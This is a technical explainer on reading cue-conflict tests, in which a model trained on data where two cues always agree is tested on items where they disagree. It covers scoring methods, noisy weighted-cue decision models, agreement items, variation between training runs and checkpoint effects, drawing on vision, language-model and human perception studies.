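# How to interpret a model's behavior when two learned cues conflict

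## What a conflict test measures

A conflict test shows which of two input properties a trained model follows when they point to different answers. The experimenter first trains the model on examples in which the two properties always go together, so that either one alone would give every correct answer. The experimenter then tests the model on new examples in which the properties point to different answers, and counts how often the model's answer agrees with each. The test uses only the model's answers, which makes it easy to run but also makes it easy to read too much into the result.

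Suppose a classifier labels each image 1 or 0. Its training images are red circles, all labeled 1, and blue squares, all labeled 0. Training adjusts the model's weights until its answers match those labels, but the images don't show whether label 1 means red or round. The test images are red squares and blue circles, so a model that uses color and a model that uses shape must give opposite answers.

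| Item | Role | Answer by color | Answer by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | Training; agreement item at test | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square | Training; agreement item at test | 0 | 0 |
| Red square | Conflict item | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | Conflict item | 0 | 1 |

A feature, or cue, is a property of the input that can predict the correct answer. The two features here are color and shape. The red circles and blue squares form an ambiguous training set, one in which two features always agree. The red squares and blue circles form the conflict set. Any new red circles and blue squares that the experimenter holds out for the test are agreement items, since the two features still point to the same answer.

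The conflict score is the share of conflict items on which the model gives the answer indicated by a named feature. On a test that sets color against shape, a color score of 0.9 is the same result as a shape score of 0.1. A color score of 0 means the model gave the shape answer on every item, so it isn't a failure.

A conflict set has no correct answers until the experimenter chooses one feature as the standard, so "accuracy" on it means agreement with that feature. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) calls the feature that defines the labels the discriminant and the other one the distractor, but a learner that has seen only ambiguous data cannot tell which is which.

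A conflict test should include both kinds of conflict item, red squares and blue circles, in equal numbers. On red squares alone, a classifier that answers 1 to anything unfamiliar gives the same answers as one that follows color. Blue circles distinguish the two, because a classifier that follows color answers 0 to them. Dasgupta and colleagues test only one of the two combinations, and a score from one combination cannot, on its own, show whether a model favors a particular feature or a particular answer.

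Agreement items check whether the model learned the task at all. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, disregard the conflict behavior of any network design that got fewer than half of its ordinary test sentences right. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, write conflict and agreement items from the same new sentence templates, so that difficulty with unfamiliar wording cannot be mistaken for an effect of the conflict. For the red-circle classifier, that would mean drawing some red circles in the same size and style as the conflict images.

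Real training sets are seldom perfectly ambiguous. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, who overlay textures on images of objects, grade the ambiguity by a match probability p, the probability that the texture belongs to the same class as the object. With K equally common classes, the information that the texture carries about the label, in bits, is

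I = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ [(1 − p) / (K − 1)].

The information in the cue is zero at p = 1/K, where the texture matches the label no more often than chance, and log₂ K bits at p = 1, the fully ambiguous case. With two classes and p = 0.9, the formula gives about 0.53 bits of a possible 1, so exceptions in a tenth of the examples remove almost half of the information.

### Where the design comes from

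Conflict tests are modeled on experiments on how people learn categories. In these experiments, a learner hears a new word for an object and then must apply it to other objects. McCoy and colleagues give the example of a blue triangle called a "blick". One learner concludes that the word means "triangle" and another that it means "blue object", and the example is consistent with both. Whatever leads a learner to one of these conclusions is an inductive bias. Dasgupta and colleagues apply the same exercise to machine learning, with invented categories "dax" and "fep" that differ in both color and shape.

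Linguists came to a related method through an argument about how children learn language. Chomsky held that children rarely hear the sentences that would settle how English forms questions, yet they all arrive at the same rule. Wilson (2006), in *Learning Phonology With Substantive Bias*, used the name "poverty of the stimulus method" for a laboratory procedure with adults. Participants hear a sound change before one vowel (for instance, from the "k" of "keep" to the "ch" of "cheap") and then decide whether it extends to words with a different vowel. Like a conflict test, this procedure uses training evidence that leaves the generalization open, although no two cues contradict each other outright.

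McCoy and colleagues tested neural networks on Chomsky's example of turning statements into questions. Their training questions fit both a rule that moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and a rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The rules differ on the statement "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", where the first produces a question beginning with "Do" and the second produces one beginning with "Don't". Warstadt and colleagues built 20 similar tasks for pretrained language models. Each pairs a grammatical feature, such as whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form, with a surface feature, such as whether "the" comes before "a".

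The best-known conflict test in computer vision comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The set has 1,280 images in 16 categories. According to the machine-learning library TensorFlow, which distributes the set, some images have matching shape and texture, and most evaluations in the original paper exclude these. Geirhos and colleagues use "cue" for a property of an object and "feature" for what a network has learned, but many other papers don't make this distinction.

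The ambiguity in this case came from ImageNet, the large collection of labeled photographs the networks had learned from, where an animal with a cat's outline normally has a cat's fur too. Because nobody designed the ambiguity, the experimenter knows much less about what else went along with each label than the person who drew the red circles does.

### Four questions about a feature

The conflict set directly measures the model's preference, its systematic tendency to follow either color or shape when the two disagree. Three other questions are easy to confuse with the question of which feature the model prefers.

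Reliance is how much a model's output changes when someone changes a feature, removes it or makes it uninformative. It can differ from preference, which is the model's tendency to follow one feature over another when the two conflict. Suppose a classifier adds 2 points for red and subtracts 2 for blue, adds 1 for a circle and subtracts 1 for a square, and answers 1 whenever the total is positive. A red square gets 1 point and a blue circle gets −1, so the classifier follows color in every conflict. But shape still changes the total on every image, and it alone determines the answer for a gray circle, where color contributes nothing.

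*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the shape-texture images, arguing that a cue may win a conflict because it is more salient in the hybrid image, and that a model may depend heavily on a cue in ordinary images without that cue dominating in conflicts. The paper instead measures how far accuracy falls when one feature at a time is suppressed, for example by removing color or by shuffling image patches to break up shape.

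A feature may also be present inside the model without affecting its answers. As a network processes an image, it computes long lists of numbers called internal activations. Researchers can freeze the network and train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to recover a feature from those activations. If the probe works on new inputs, the feature is decodable. For example, the red-circle classifier might answer by color every time even though a probe can recover shape almost perfectly.

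The remaining question is whether the feature is available, meaning that it is encoded in a form that a simple readout or a little further training can use. Warstadt and colleagues study this by replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the ambiguous training examples with examples that support the grammatical feature and contradict the surface one, to see how few are enough to change the model's choice. The equivalent for the red-circle classifier would be to include a few red squares with label 0 among thousands of ordinary training images. For a related purpose, Park and colleagues fit simple classifiers to frozen networks to find out how easily a classifier can follow texture when the underlying representation is fixed.

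Some methods for repairing models, such as Deep Feature Reweighting, assume that a network has learned both the intended feature and the misleading one, even if it mainly uses the misleading one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes this assumption as highly nontrivial and still lacking theoretical justification.

Measuring a preference between two features also requires that the model encode both. Warstadt and colleagues interpret a model's choice only after it passes control tasks, in which the model trains on labels that follow one feature unambiguously. If a model cannot learn to tell circles from squares even when shape alone predicts the label, its color score is weak evidence of how it weighs color against shape.

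### Chance level and the three scores

Chance level is the average score of random answers, which is 0.5 when each item has two possible answers. On 100 independent conflict items, random answers score between about 0.40 and 0.60 about 95% of the time, so a single score of 0.56 is weak evidence of a preference for either cue.

With K possible answers, a random guess matches the color answer with probability 1/K, the shape answer with probability 1/K, and neither with probability (K − 2)/K. If the example had ten shapes, each with its own color during training, these probabilities would be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A shape score of 0.5 would then be far above chance, and the color score could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Park and colleagues therefore report both conflict accuracy, the share of answers that match the object, and texture-choice rate, the share that match the texture, for the same conflict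 images.

K depends on which answers the experimenter permits. Geirhos and colleagues map the 1,000 ImageNet classes onto their 16 categories. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn that restricting the permitted answers can change the recorded answer as well as the chance level. For example, if a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, a test that permits only "cat" and "dog" will record "cat".

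Accuracy against one feature's labels is the simplest of the three common scores. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) uses it on the same question-formation task as McCoy and colleagues, where a model that always applies the grammatical rule scores 100% on the conflict set and one that always applies the word-order rule scores 0%. Dasgupta and colleagues subtract 0.5 from the accuracy, so their score runs from −0.5 to 0.5, with zero meaning no bias. When output is free-form, low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the model followed the other rule, because its output may fit neither. McCoy and colleagues dealt with this by scoring only the first word of each question, after checking that it was nearly always one of the two auxiliaries.

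Warstadt and colleagues use the Matthews correlation, which compares the model's answers with the labels that one feature implies. Let a be the number of items where both are 1, b the number where both are 0, c the number where the model answers 1 and the feature implies 0, and d the number where the model answers 0 and the feature implies 1. Then

M = (ab − cd) / √[(a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d)].

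M is 1 if the model always follows the named feature, −1 if it always follows the other, and 0 if its answers are unrelated to either. On a balanced conflict set with errors spread evenly over both kinds of item, M is twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 0.75 gives an M of 0.5. This relation doesn't generally hold when the errors are uneven. A classifier that answers 1 to all 50 red squares and to 25 of 50 blue circles also has a color accuracy of 0.75, but its correlation with the color labels is about 0.58. If the classifier gives the same answer to every item, the formula divides zero by zero, and software conventionally reports 0.

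The usual score for shape-texture images is the ratio n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture), where n_shape is the number of answers that match the shape category and n_texture is the number that match the texture category. Suppose a network sees 1,000 conflict images and gives the shape category on 300, the texture category on 500 and some other category on 200. Its accuracy against shape is 0.30 and its ratio is 0.375. Kim and colleagues object that because the ratio leaves out the 200 other answers, it doesn't show how often the network recognized either cue. Picking categories at random gives a ratio of about 0.5, regardless of the number of categories. In the red-circle test, every answer matches one feature or the other, so the ratio equals the accuracy.

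### What a middle score can mean

Suppose the red-circle classifier comes out at 0.5, or at 0.6, or a batch of such classifiers averages that. It is tempting to write down "no preference" and move on. At least seven different situations can produce such a number:

- Mixing, where the decision of one trained model depends on both features. The classifier may go by overall resemblance to its training examples, and a red square resembles the red circles in one respect and the blue squares in another. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a learner of this kind as indifferent. It may also have a stricter rule, such as answering 1 only to things that are both red and round.
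- A third feature, meaning any property other than the two under test that also predicted the training labels and that the model may follow. If all the red circles stood in the left half of the picture and the test images place shapes anywhere, a classifier that goes by position will give answers unrelated to color or shape. Burgert and colleagues make the point about shape-texture tests, which leave no place for color as an influence of its own.
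- Neither feature encoded. The classifier represents neither color nor shape in any usable way, perhaps because training failed.
- Different training runs following different features. A training run is one training of a model, and its random seed fixes chance details such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If half the runs follow color and half follow shape, the average describes none of them.
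- Memorized cases without a general rule. The classifier has stored particular training images with their labels, and its answer to a red square depends on accidents of which stored image comes closest. Qin and colleagues treat memorization of individual sentence patterns as an outcome separate from learning either grammatical or word-order rules.
- A constant answer. The classifier answers 1 to every conflict item, which agrees with color on the red squares and with shape on the blue circles.
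- Unreadable test items. The squares may be so small or blurred that their corners disappear. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard to recognize for people and networks alike, and Kim and colleagues show a keyboard that has all but vanished under elephant skin.

Some of these overlap. A classifier that encodes neither color nor shape but still labels new red circles correctly must be using a third feature or its memory of similar images. The strict rule, which requires both red and round, answers 0 to red squares and blue circles, so the conflict set alone can't distinguish it from a rule that always answers 0. Only the agreement items can, because the strict rule answers 1 to red circles.

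## Working out what score each explanation predicts

Explanations that predict the same score on conflict items often predict different scores on other items. A simple decision model makes those predictions explicit by treating the classifier's answer as the result of a weighted sum of cues plus noise. Real networks are more complicated, but this model is enough to show which results can occur together.

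### Weights and noise

Let a be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let b be +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. A third feature c, such as position in the picture, is +1 when it points to label 1 and −1 when it points to label 0. A cue that is absent from the image counts as 0. The evidence for label 1 is

evidence = wA·a + wB·b + wC·c + noise,

where each weight w gives the strength of one cue and the noise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The model answers 1 if the evidence is above zero and 0 otherwise.

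A trained classifier usually gives the same answer every time it sees the same image, so the noise comes from other differences between images, such as size or shade, that happen to affect the answer. For example, Dasgupta and colleagues trained a linear model, a similarity-based model and a small neural network on points in a plane, where the two coordinates were equally strong cues. The conflict score was exactly at chance for all three. The linear model's boundary between the two answers runs through the middle of the cluster of test points, so about half of them fall on each side.

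Set wC to 0 for now. On a red square the evidence is wA − wB plus noise, and the model follows color when this is positive. On a blue circle the signs reverse and the probability is the same. The share of conflict items that follow color is therefore

Φ((wA − wB)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For agreement items the weights add, which gives Φ((wA + wB)/σ). If shape is absent, as in a colored blur, color alone gives the right answer with probability Φ(wA/σ).

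| Color weight, shape weight | σ | Conflict items that follow color | Agreement items correct | Correct from color alone | Correct from shape alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.05 | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2 | 84% | about 100% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 1 | 58% | 84% | 73% | 66% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2 | 50% | about 100% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 0, 0 | any | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
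| 1, 0 | 5 | 58% | 58% | 58% | 50% |

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the conflict score ranges from 58% to about 100% depending only on the noise. A score near 100% doesn't show that the model uses only color, because at σ = 0.05 a model with these weights follows color in every conflict and would still classify almost every colorless shape correctly. A score of 58% doesn't show that the model mixes the cues either, because a classifier that uses only color also scores 58% when the noise is large enough. Equal weights and zero weights both give 50%, and only the other columns distinguish them.

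Agreement items supply the missing equation. Write z for the inverse of Φ, so that a score of 84% corresponds to z = 1 and a score of 58% to z = 0.2. Then

wA/σ = (z_agreement + z_conflict)/2 and wB/σ = (z_agreement − z_conflict)/2.

An agreement score of 84% and a conflict score of 58% give weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The calculation needs an agreement score below 100%. At 100%, z has no upper limit, so the data give only a lower bound on each weight.

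The formulas also assume that every conflict image presents both cues at full strength. Kim and colleagues show that the standard shape-texture images separate the cues imperfectly. Suppose the weights are equal at 0.5 and σ is 0.2, but the shapes appear at half strength, so that b is ±0.5. The model then follows color in Φ(1.25), or 89%, of the conflicts because the images show shape more weakly, not because the model prefers color.

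A third feature can also hide a preference. For example, a model might give weights of 0.3 to color, 0.1 to shape and 0.5 to position, with σ at 0.2. If position is neutral in the test images, the model follows color in 84% of conflicts. If position varies at random, the model follows color in nearly all the conflicts where position supports color and in 7% of the others, an average of 53%. The model would then look almost indifferent between color and shape, even though it weighs color three times as heavily.

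When there are more than two possible labels, the share of conflict items answered with neither cue's label helps distinguish equal weighting from guessing. If the two cues have equal weight and the noise is small, nearly every answer matches one cue or the other, whereas most random guesses among ten labels match neither. Park and colleagues report two results on textured digits with similar rates of digit answers but different rates of answers matching neither cue. A small network trained on textures that always matched the digit gave the digit's label on 48% of conflict images and the texture's label on 40%, so 12% matched neither. Simple classifiers on frozen networks, fitted with textures that matched half the time, gave the digit's label on 50.5% and the texture's on 17%. Nearly a third of their answers matched neither, so a large part of their errors came from failing to recognize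 the digit.

### Rules that give one answer to every conflict

The ambiguous training set determines the answer for red circles and blue squares, but not for red squares or blue circles. Red squares and blue circles could each get either answer, so exactly four noise-free rules on color and shape fit the training data perfectly. Two of them are "follow color" and "follow shape". The other two are "answer 1 if the object is red or round" and "answer 1 if the object is red and round".

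The "or" rule outputs 1 for every conflict item and the "and" rule outputs 0, so both score exactly 50% on a balanced conflict set. Both rules are deterministic and depend on both features, so these scores don't indicate indifference between color and shape in any useful sense.

Adding a constant k to the evidence, which moves the threshold between the two answers, is enough to produce the "or" and "and" rules. With equal weights of 0.5, any k between −1 and 1 still classifies the noise-free training images correctly. On conflict items, color and shape cancel, leaving only k and the noise. If k is 0.1 and σ is 0.05, the model answers 1 for 98% of both red squares and blue circles, which is nearly the "or" rule. A negative k gives the "and" rule. Equal weights therefore produce a varied mix of answers only when the threshold is close to the middle or the noise is large compared with k.

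The conflict score doesn't show this because it averages over the two kinds of conflict item, so the table below lists all four cue combinations separately. Each entry is the percentage of items to which the model answers 1.

| Model | Red circle | Blue square | Red square | Blue circle | Color score on conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows color | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Follows shape | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
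| Red or round | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Red and round | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Equal weights, threshold in the middle, some noise | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Coin flip | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always answers 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

A small test can tell these patterns apart. With 50 red squares, a coin flip gives 18 to 32 answers of 1 about 95% of the time, while the "or" rule gives 50 and the "and" rule gives none. The agreement items then separate the "or" rule from a model that always answers 1.

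If a test included only one of the two conflict combinations, each of these rules would look like a complete preference for one cue. On red squares alone, the "or" rule scores 100% for color and the "and" rule scores 0%.

The four-cell table can't distinguish every pair of explanations either. If half the training runs follow color and half follow shape, the pooled percentages are 100, 0, 50 and 50, the same as for equal weights with noise.

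### Randomizing a cue and removing it

A common way to measure reliance is to make a cue uninformative by randomizing it. For a cue with only two values, this produces no new kind of image. If the experimenter assigns shapes at random to red and blue objects, half the images turn out to be agreement items and half conflict items. The accuracy by color is then

(agreement score + conflict score)/2.

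When the experimenter randomizes shape, a classifier with equal weights scores 100% on agreement items and 50% on conflict items, so its accuracy by color is 75%. Someone who saw only this figure might conclude that the model mostly uses color, but its accuracy by shape would also be 75% if the experimenter randomized color instead. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 at σ = 0.2, the accuracy by color is 92%, the average of 100% and 84%. Anyone with the four-cell table can calculate these figures without another test.

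Setting a cue to a neutral value adds information because it creates an image outside the four cells. Gray is a reasonable neutral value between red and blue. The prediction for shape alone, Φ(wB/σ), depends on the color contributing nothing.

Many cues have no neutral value. Suppose the training images with label 1 carry a watermark and those with label 0 don't. Removing the watermark makes an image look, in this respect, like a training image with label 0, so the missing mark counts as −1 in the decision model, not 0. Coding it as 0 doesn't make it neutral, because a weight of 1 on a cue coded 1 or 0 is equivalent to a weight of 0.5 on a cue coded +1 or −1, plus a constant of 0.5. The same problem arises with a word that appears in every sentence of one class and none of the other.

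*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures an input's effect by replacing it with a reference value meant to be neutral for the domain, commonly zero. In the paper's example of a unit that predicts heart attacks, a zero on the chest-pain input means the patient has no chest pain. A doctor would count that as evidence against a heart attack, so the result describes a change from one informative value to another.

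A cue that the model has never learned may still affect its answers. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports on networks that learned to classify images from a symbol, a statistical pattern or both. Networks trained on symbols alone classified symbols with 100% accuracy, but only 68% when the test images also contained the pattern. The decision model predicts no drop when the pattern's weight is zero, so the unfamiliar pattern evidently disrupted the answers. Adding or removing a cue can do the same in any test that produces images unlike those in training.

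### What agreement items rule out

Suppose the red-circle classifier scores 50% on conflict items and 99% on agreement items that it has never seen. Guessing or always giving the same answer would score only 50% on the agreement items, so the classifier must be using something in the new images that correlates with the label. Anyone who proposes that it encodes neither feature therefore also has to explain the 99%, either by a third feature or by overlap with memorized images.

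This argument works only if the agreement items are new to the network. A network can fit its training images by memorizing accidental details of each one, so perfect training accuracy shows little about what it learned. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) reviews research on networks that fit noise and notes that training success, learning the signal and fitting the noise need not progress together. New items that are near copies of training images have the same weakness as the training images themselves.

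If a model makes no errors on 300 fresh agreement items, its true accuracy is very probably above 99%, which corresponds to z above 2.33 in the decision model. If the conflict score is 50% and only color and shape matter, each cue must supply half of that, so wA/σ and wB/σ are both above 1.16. The model should then get at least 88% right from color alone and at least 88% right from shape alone, provided that neutral versions of both cues exist. Scores well below 88% are evidence against one model mixing the two features. If both scores are near 50%, a third feature becomes the leading candidate. An even split between color-following and shape-following runs would give an average of 75% on each cue.

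Agreement items must also come from the same domain as the conflict items. Suppose the classifier learned from clean drawings and the conflict items are photographs. Its 99% accuracy on new drawings shows that it learned the task, but not that it can recognize red or round things in photographs. If it gets only 55% of photographed red circles and blue squares right, it has failed to transfer what it learned, and a conflict score near 50% isn't evidence of indifference. A classifier that relied only on color would score nearly the same, since at σ = 8 a color weight of 1 and a shape weight of 0 produce 55% on both agreement and conflict items. Warstadt and colleagues guard against this problem by using shared sentence templates.

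A third feature, such as position, can also affect scores on agreement items. A model that uses only position will score near 100% on fresh agreement items if position goes with the label, as it did in training, but 50% if position is random. A large gap between a model's scores on these two sets suggests that it depends on some property that changed between them. For the earlier weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, randomizing position lowers the agreement score from about 100% to 65%.

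### How perception researchers estimate weights

Psychologists who study human vision have used a version of this model for decades. People judge depth from several cues at once, including surface texture, motion and the difference between the two eyes' views. In *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination*, Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995) propose that the visual system takes a weighted average of the depths the cues indicate, as long as the cues don't disagree too much. They also describe an experiment in which viewers reported only which of two directions a figure was rotating. Those choices were fitted by a linear combination with noise added at the end, which is the same form as the decision model here.

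From two-way choices between fixed cues, an experimenter can estimate only the difference in weights relative to the noise. But because depth varies continuously, the experimenter can use it to estimate the weight itself. Suppose motion indicates a depth of 8 cm and texture indicates 10 cm. The experimenter finds a comparison object, with both cues in agreement, that looks equally deep. If that object is 8.92 cm deep, the extra 2 cm indicated by texture has increased the perceived depth by 0.92 cm, so the weight of texture is 0.92/2 = 0.46.

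In one experiment, Landy and colleagues obtained a texture weight of 0.46 in this way, using rotating cylinders covered in dark spots. Each viewer saw two cylinders and pressed a key to choose the deeper one. Each answer was still a two-way choice, but many comparisons at different depths showed when the cylinders looked equally deep. A similar procedure would work for the red-circle classifier if its response to color changes smoothly. The experimenter could show squares in shades from gray to red and find the shade at which the classifier gives each answer half the time. With weights of 0.6 for color and 0.4 for shape, this happens two-thirds of the way to full red, since 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. That shade gives the ratio of the weights regardless of the amount of noise.

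Landy and colleagues recommend small conflicts because the visual system may discount or ignore a cue when cues differ far more than they do in ordinary scenes. The weights that hold for small conflicts then no longer apply. A red square is the largest conflict the two features allow, so the score may show how a classifier handles extreme conflict but little about the weights it uses on ordinary images. Landy and colleagues also found that degrading a cue lowered its weight. In some degraded displays, the texture and motion weights added up to less than one. They attribute the shortfall to other signs that the display was flat, which count as a third feature in the decision model.

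Another method from this field doesn't require the cues to conflict. If someone combines two imprecise cues, their judgments should be more precise with both cues than with the better one alone. The ideal combination weights each cue in proportion to the inverse of its variance, so if one cue has half the standard deviation of the other, it gets a weight of 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception* (Allen and Goldreich, 2026) compared this ideal with a simple average and with reliance on the better cue alone. Participants judged the size of a disk held between thumb and finger, and the ideal combination described their judgments best.

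*Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements* reports that people judged weight more precisely when they both saw and felt an object than with the better single cue, but the improvement was smaller than the ideal predicts. Six of the thirty participants did better with a single cue, though measurement noise may account for some of these cases.

The corresponding sign in a classifier is higher accuracy with both cues than with either alone. In the decision model with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and σ = 1, accuracy is 84% with both cues, 73% with color alone and 66% with shape alone. At σ = 0.05 all three are about 100%, so the experimenter would have to blur or darken the images until the model makes errors for the comparison to be informative.

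### What output probabilities add

A classifier normally computes a probability for each label before it answers, which provides the kind of graded response that perception researchers have to reconstruct. The useful measure is the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of label 1. It is zero when both labels are equally probable and moves further from zero as the evidence for either label gets stronger.

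Suppose the average log-odds are +5 for red circles, −5 for blue squares, +1 for red squares and −1 for blue circles. Judged only by its answers, this model follows color in every conflict. But changing blue to red raises the log-odds by 6 on average, and changing square to circle raises them by 4, so shape also affects the output. With each cue coded as +1 or −1, color has a weight of 3 and shape has a weight of 2. The four averages can also show a shifted threshold. Averages of +6, −4, +1 and +1, in the same order, give both cues a weight of 2.5 and a constant of 1, which is the pattern of an "or" rule.

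Conflict items alone are still not enough, because a probability of 0.5 on a red square may mean that two strong cues cancel or that neither cue has any effect. Dejl and colleagues give the example of a network unit that computes 0.9 times one input minus the other and outputs zero whenever the result is negative. When both inputs are 1, the output is zero, and a slight change to either leaves it at zero. Explanation methods that measure the effect of slight changes therefore give both inputs an importance of zero, although removing the second would raise the output to 0.9. For the classifier, the agreement items distinguish these two cases, because two strong cues that cancel on a red square add up on a red circle.

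As with averages of answers, a mean probability of 0.5 can come from items that are all near 0.5 or from items split between 0.02 and 0.98, and only a plot of the individual values can show which. The size of the log-odds also depends on how the model was trained and for how long, so interpreting the ratio of two weights within one model is safer than comparing raw values between models.

The table below gives the predictions for the red-circle test, assuming balanced conflict items, a usable neutral value for each cue, and agreement items in the same style as the conflict items. The predictions for a third feature also assume that it varies at random in the test images.

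| Explanation | Conflict score for color | Fresh agreement items | Color alone; shape alone | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues used, color stronger (0.6 and 0.4, σ = 0.2) | 84% | About 100% | 99.9%; 98% | Log-odds change with both cues |
| Both cues used equally (σ = 0.2) | 50% | About 100% | 99%; 99% | Mixed answers to both kinds of conflict item |
| "Or" rule or "and" rule | Exactly 50% | 100% | Anywhere from 50% to 100%, depending on how the model treats the neutral value | One constant answer to all conflict items |
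| Third feature only | About 50% | About 50% | About 50%; about 50% | Near 100% on agreement items that keep the third feature |
| Neither cue encoded and nothing else learned | About 50% | About 50% | About 50%; about 50% | Fails on every kind of fresh item |
| Half the runs follow color, half follow shape | 50% on average | About 100% | 75% on average for each | Single runs score near 0% or 100% |
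| Memorized cases | Any value | High only for items close to training images | No fixed prediction | Answers depend on which training image is closest |
| Same answer to everything | Exactly 50% | 50% | 50%; 50% | Red circles and blue squares get the same label |
| Unreadable items or failure to transfer | About 50% | About 50% | About 50%; about 50% | Near 100% on agreement items in the training style |

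## Splitting the average by training run, checkpoint and item

Suppose an experimenter trains the red-circle classifier ten times and the color scores average 50%. If all ten classifiers scored 50%, each may be mixing color and shape. If five scored 100% and five scored 0%, each classifier follows a single feature in every conflict, so the average is not evidence of mixing. The ten individual scores are enough to distinguish these cases, and their standard deviation is zero in the first and about 50 percentage points in the second.

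Results can vary widely between training runs. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a web agent to click a filter it had been ignoring. Across five training runs, the agent clicked correctly on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the test screens. The mean was 53%, but no run scored within 20 points of it. The study didn't test conflicting cues, but an average conflict score can mislead in the same way.

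### Runs that learn different rules

Qin and colleagues studied this kind of split with small language models, using 50 random seeds for each training set in their main experiments. One of their tasks is the question-formation task described earlier. In the other, tense inflection, the model rewrites a past-tense sentence in the present. In "My zebra behind the peacock smiled", the verb becomes "smiles" whether it agrees with the subject or with the nearest noun. In the conflict sentence "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", agreement with the subject gives "smiles", while agreement with the nearest noun gives "smile". The first is called the hierarchical rule because it depends on sentence structure, and the second is called the linear rule. The conflict score is the share of answers that fit the hierarchical rule.

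Every model reached 100% on new ambiguous sentences. The rule a model used in conflicts depended heavily on whether training included center-embedded sentences, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here". Such sentences would reveal the correct rule in question formation, so they appeared only in a side task where the model copied statements. Without them, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were center-embedded, the models strongly favored that rule.

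Qin and colleagues then mixed center-embedded statements with right-branching ones, where the extra clause comes at the end, in five proportions. When the statements were mostly of one kind, most runs learned the same rule. With a more even mix, some runs ended at 100%, some at 0%, and others never settled. Two runs with the same data mix, the same settings and perfect accuracy on ambiguous sentences could therefore follow opposite rules.

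Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained question-formation models of different depths, with 80 seeds for each setting. When 90% of the rule-inducing sentences favored the hierarchical rule, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, while the three-layer models' scores formed a single peak near 70%. If 70% of the six-layer runs had scored 100% and the rest 0%, the two depths would have had about the same average. Zhao and colleagues think the three-layer models were too small to learn either rule, so the single peak isn't good evidence that those models mixed the two rules.

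Two peaks can also be an artifact of scoring each answer as right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues checked this using the models' loss, a continuous measure that is higher when a model assigns less probability to the correct output, and the two peaks remained. They also applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of scores departs from the closest distribution with one peak, and found a statistically significant departure.

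Not every run falls into a peak. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses. In training, every string labeled true had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, while every string labeled false had neither property. The conflict strings, such as "())(", have equal numbers but aren't properly nested. Sixty-six networks followed the counting rule on every conflict string, and 28 followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of them. The other 176, about two-thirds of the total, scored somewhere in between, although Li and colleagues conclude that networks either follow a rule or don't. Similarly, Qin and colleagues found two clear peaks only after they excluded unstable runs.

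### Scores that change during training

A middle score may also come from measuring a run while its behavior is still changing. Qin and colleagues trained each model for 300,000 steps and measured its conflict score every 2,000 steps. They summarized the instability of a run by its total variation,

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|,

where Acc_t is the conflict score at checkpoint t and |T| is the number of checkpoints. This is the average change from one checkpoint to the next. A run that alternates between 0% and 100% has a TV of 1. A run that rises once from 0% to 100% over 150 checkpoints has a TV of about 0.007, and one that stays at 50% throughout has a TV of zero. A low TV therefore shows that a run is stable but not which rule it follows, if any.

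On the five data mixes, all the stable runs ended at 100% or 0%. The less stable a run was, the less consistently the model applied either rule at the end. Accuracy on ambiguous sentences stayed steady throughout, so the usual training curves did not show the instability.

The choice of checkpoint can change the conclusion. On the original question-formation data, every run scored 0% when its training loss stopped improving, so an experimenter who stopped there would have reported that every model preferred the linear rule. Scores began to rise only later, often with large swings, and stopping at different points during those swings could have produced very different scores.

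The same score can also have different causes at different checkpoints. Li and colleagues found that many one-layer networks scored about 55% before they learned the counting rule. At the saved checkpoints with this score, the networks almost always judged a conflict string by its first symbol alone. Deeper networks passed through the same range without using this first-symbol rule.

### Stable models without a general rule

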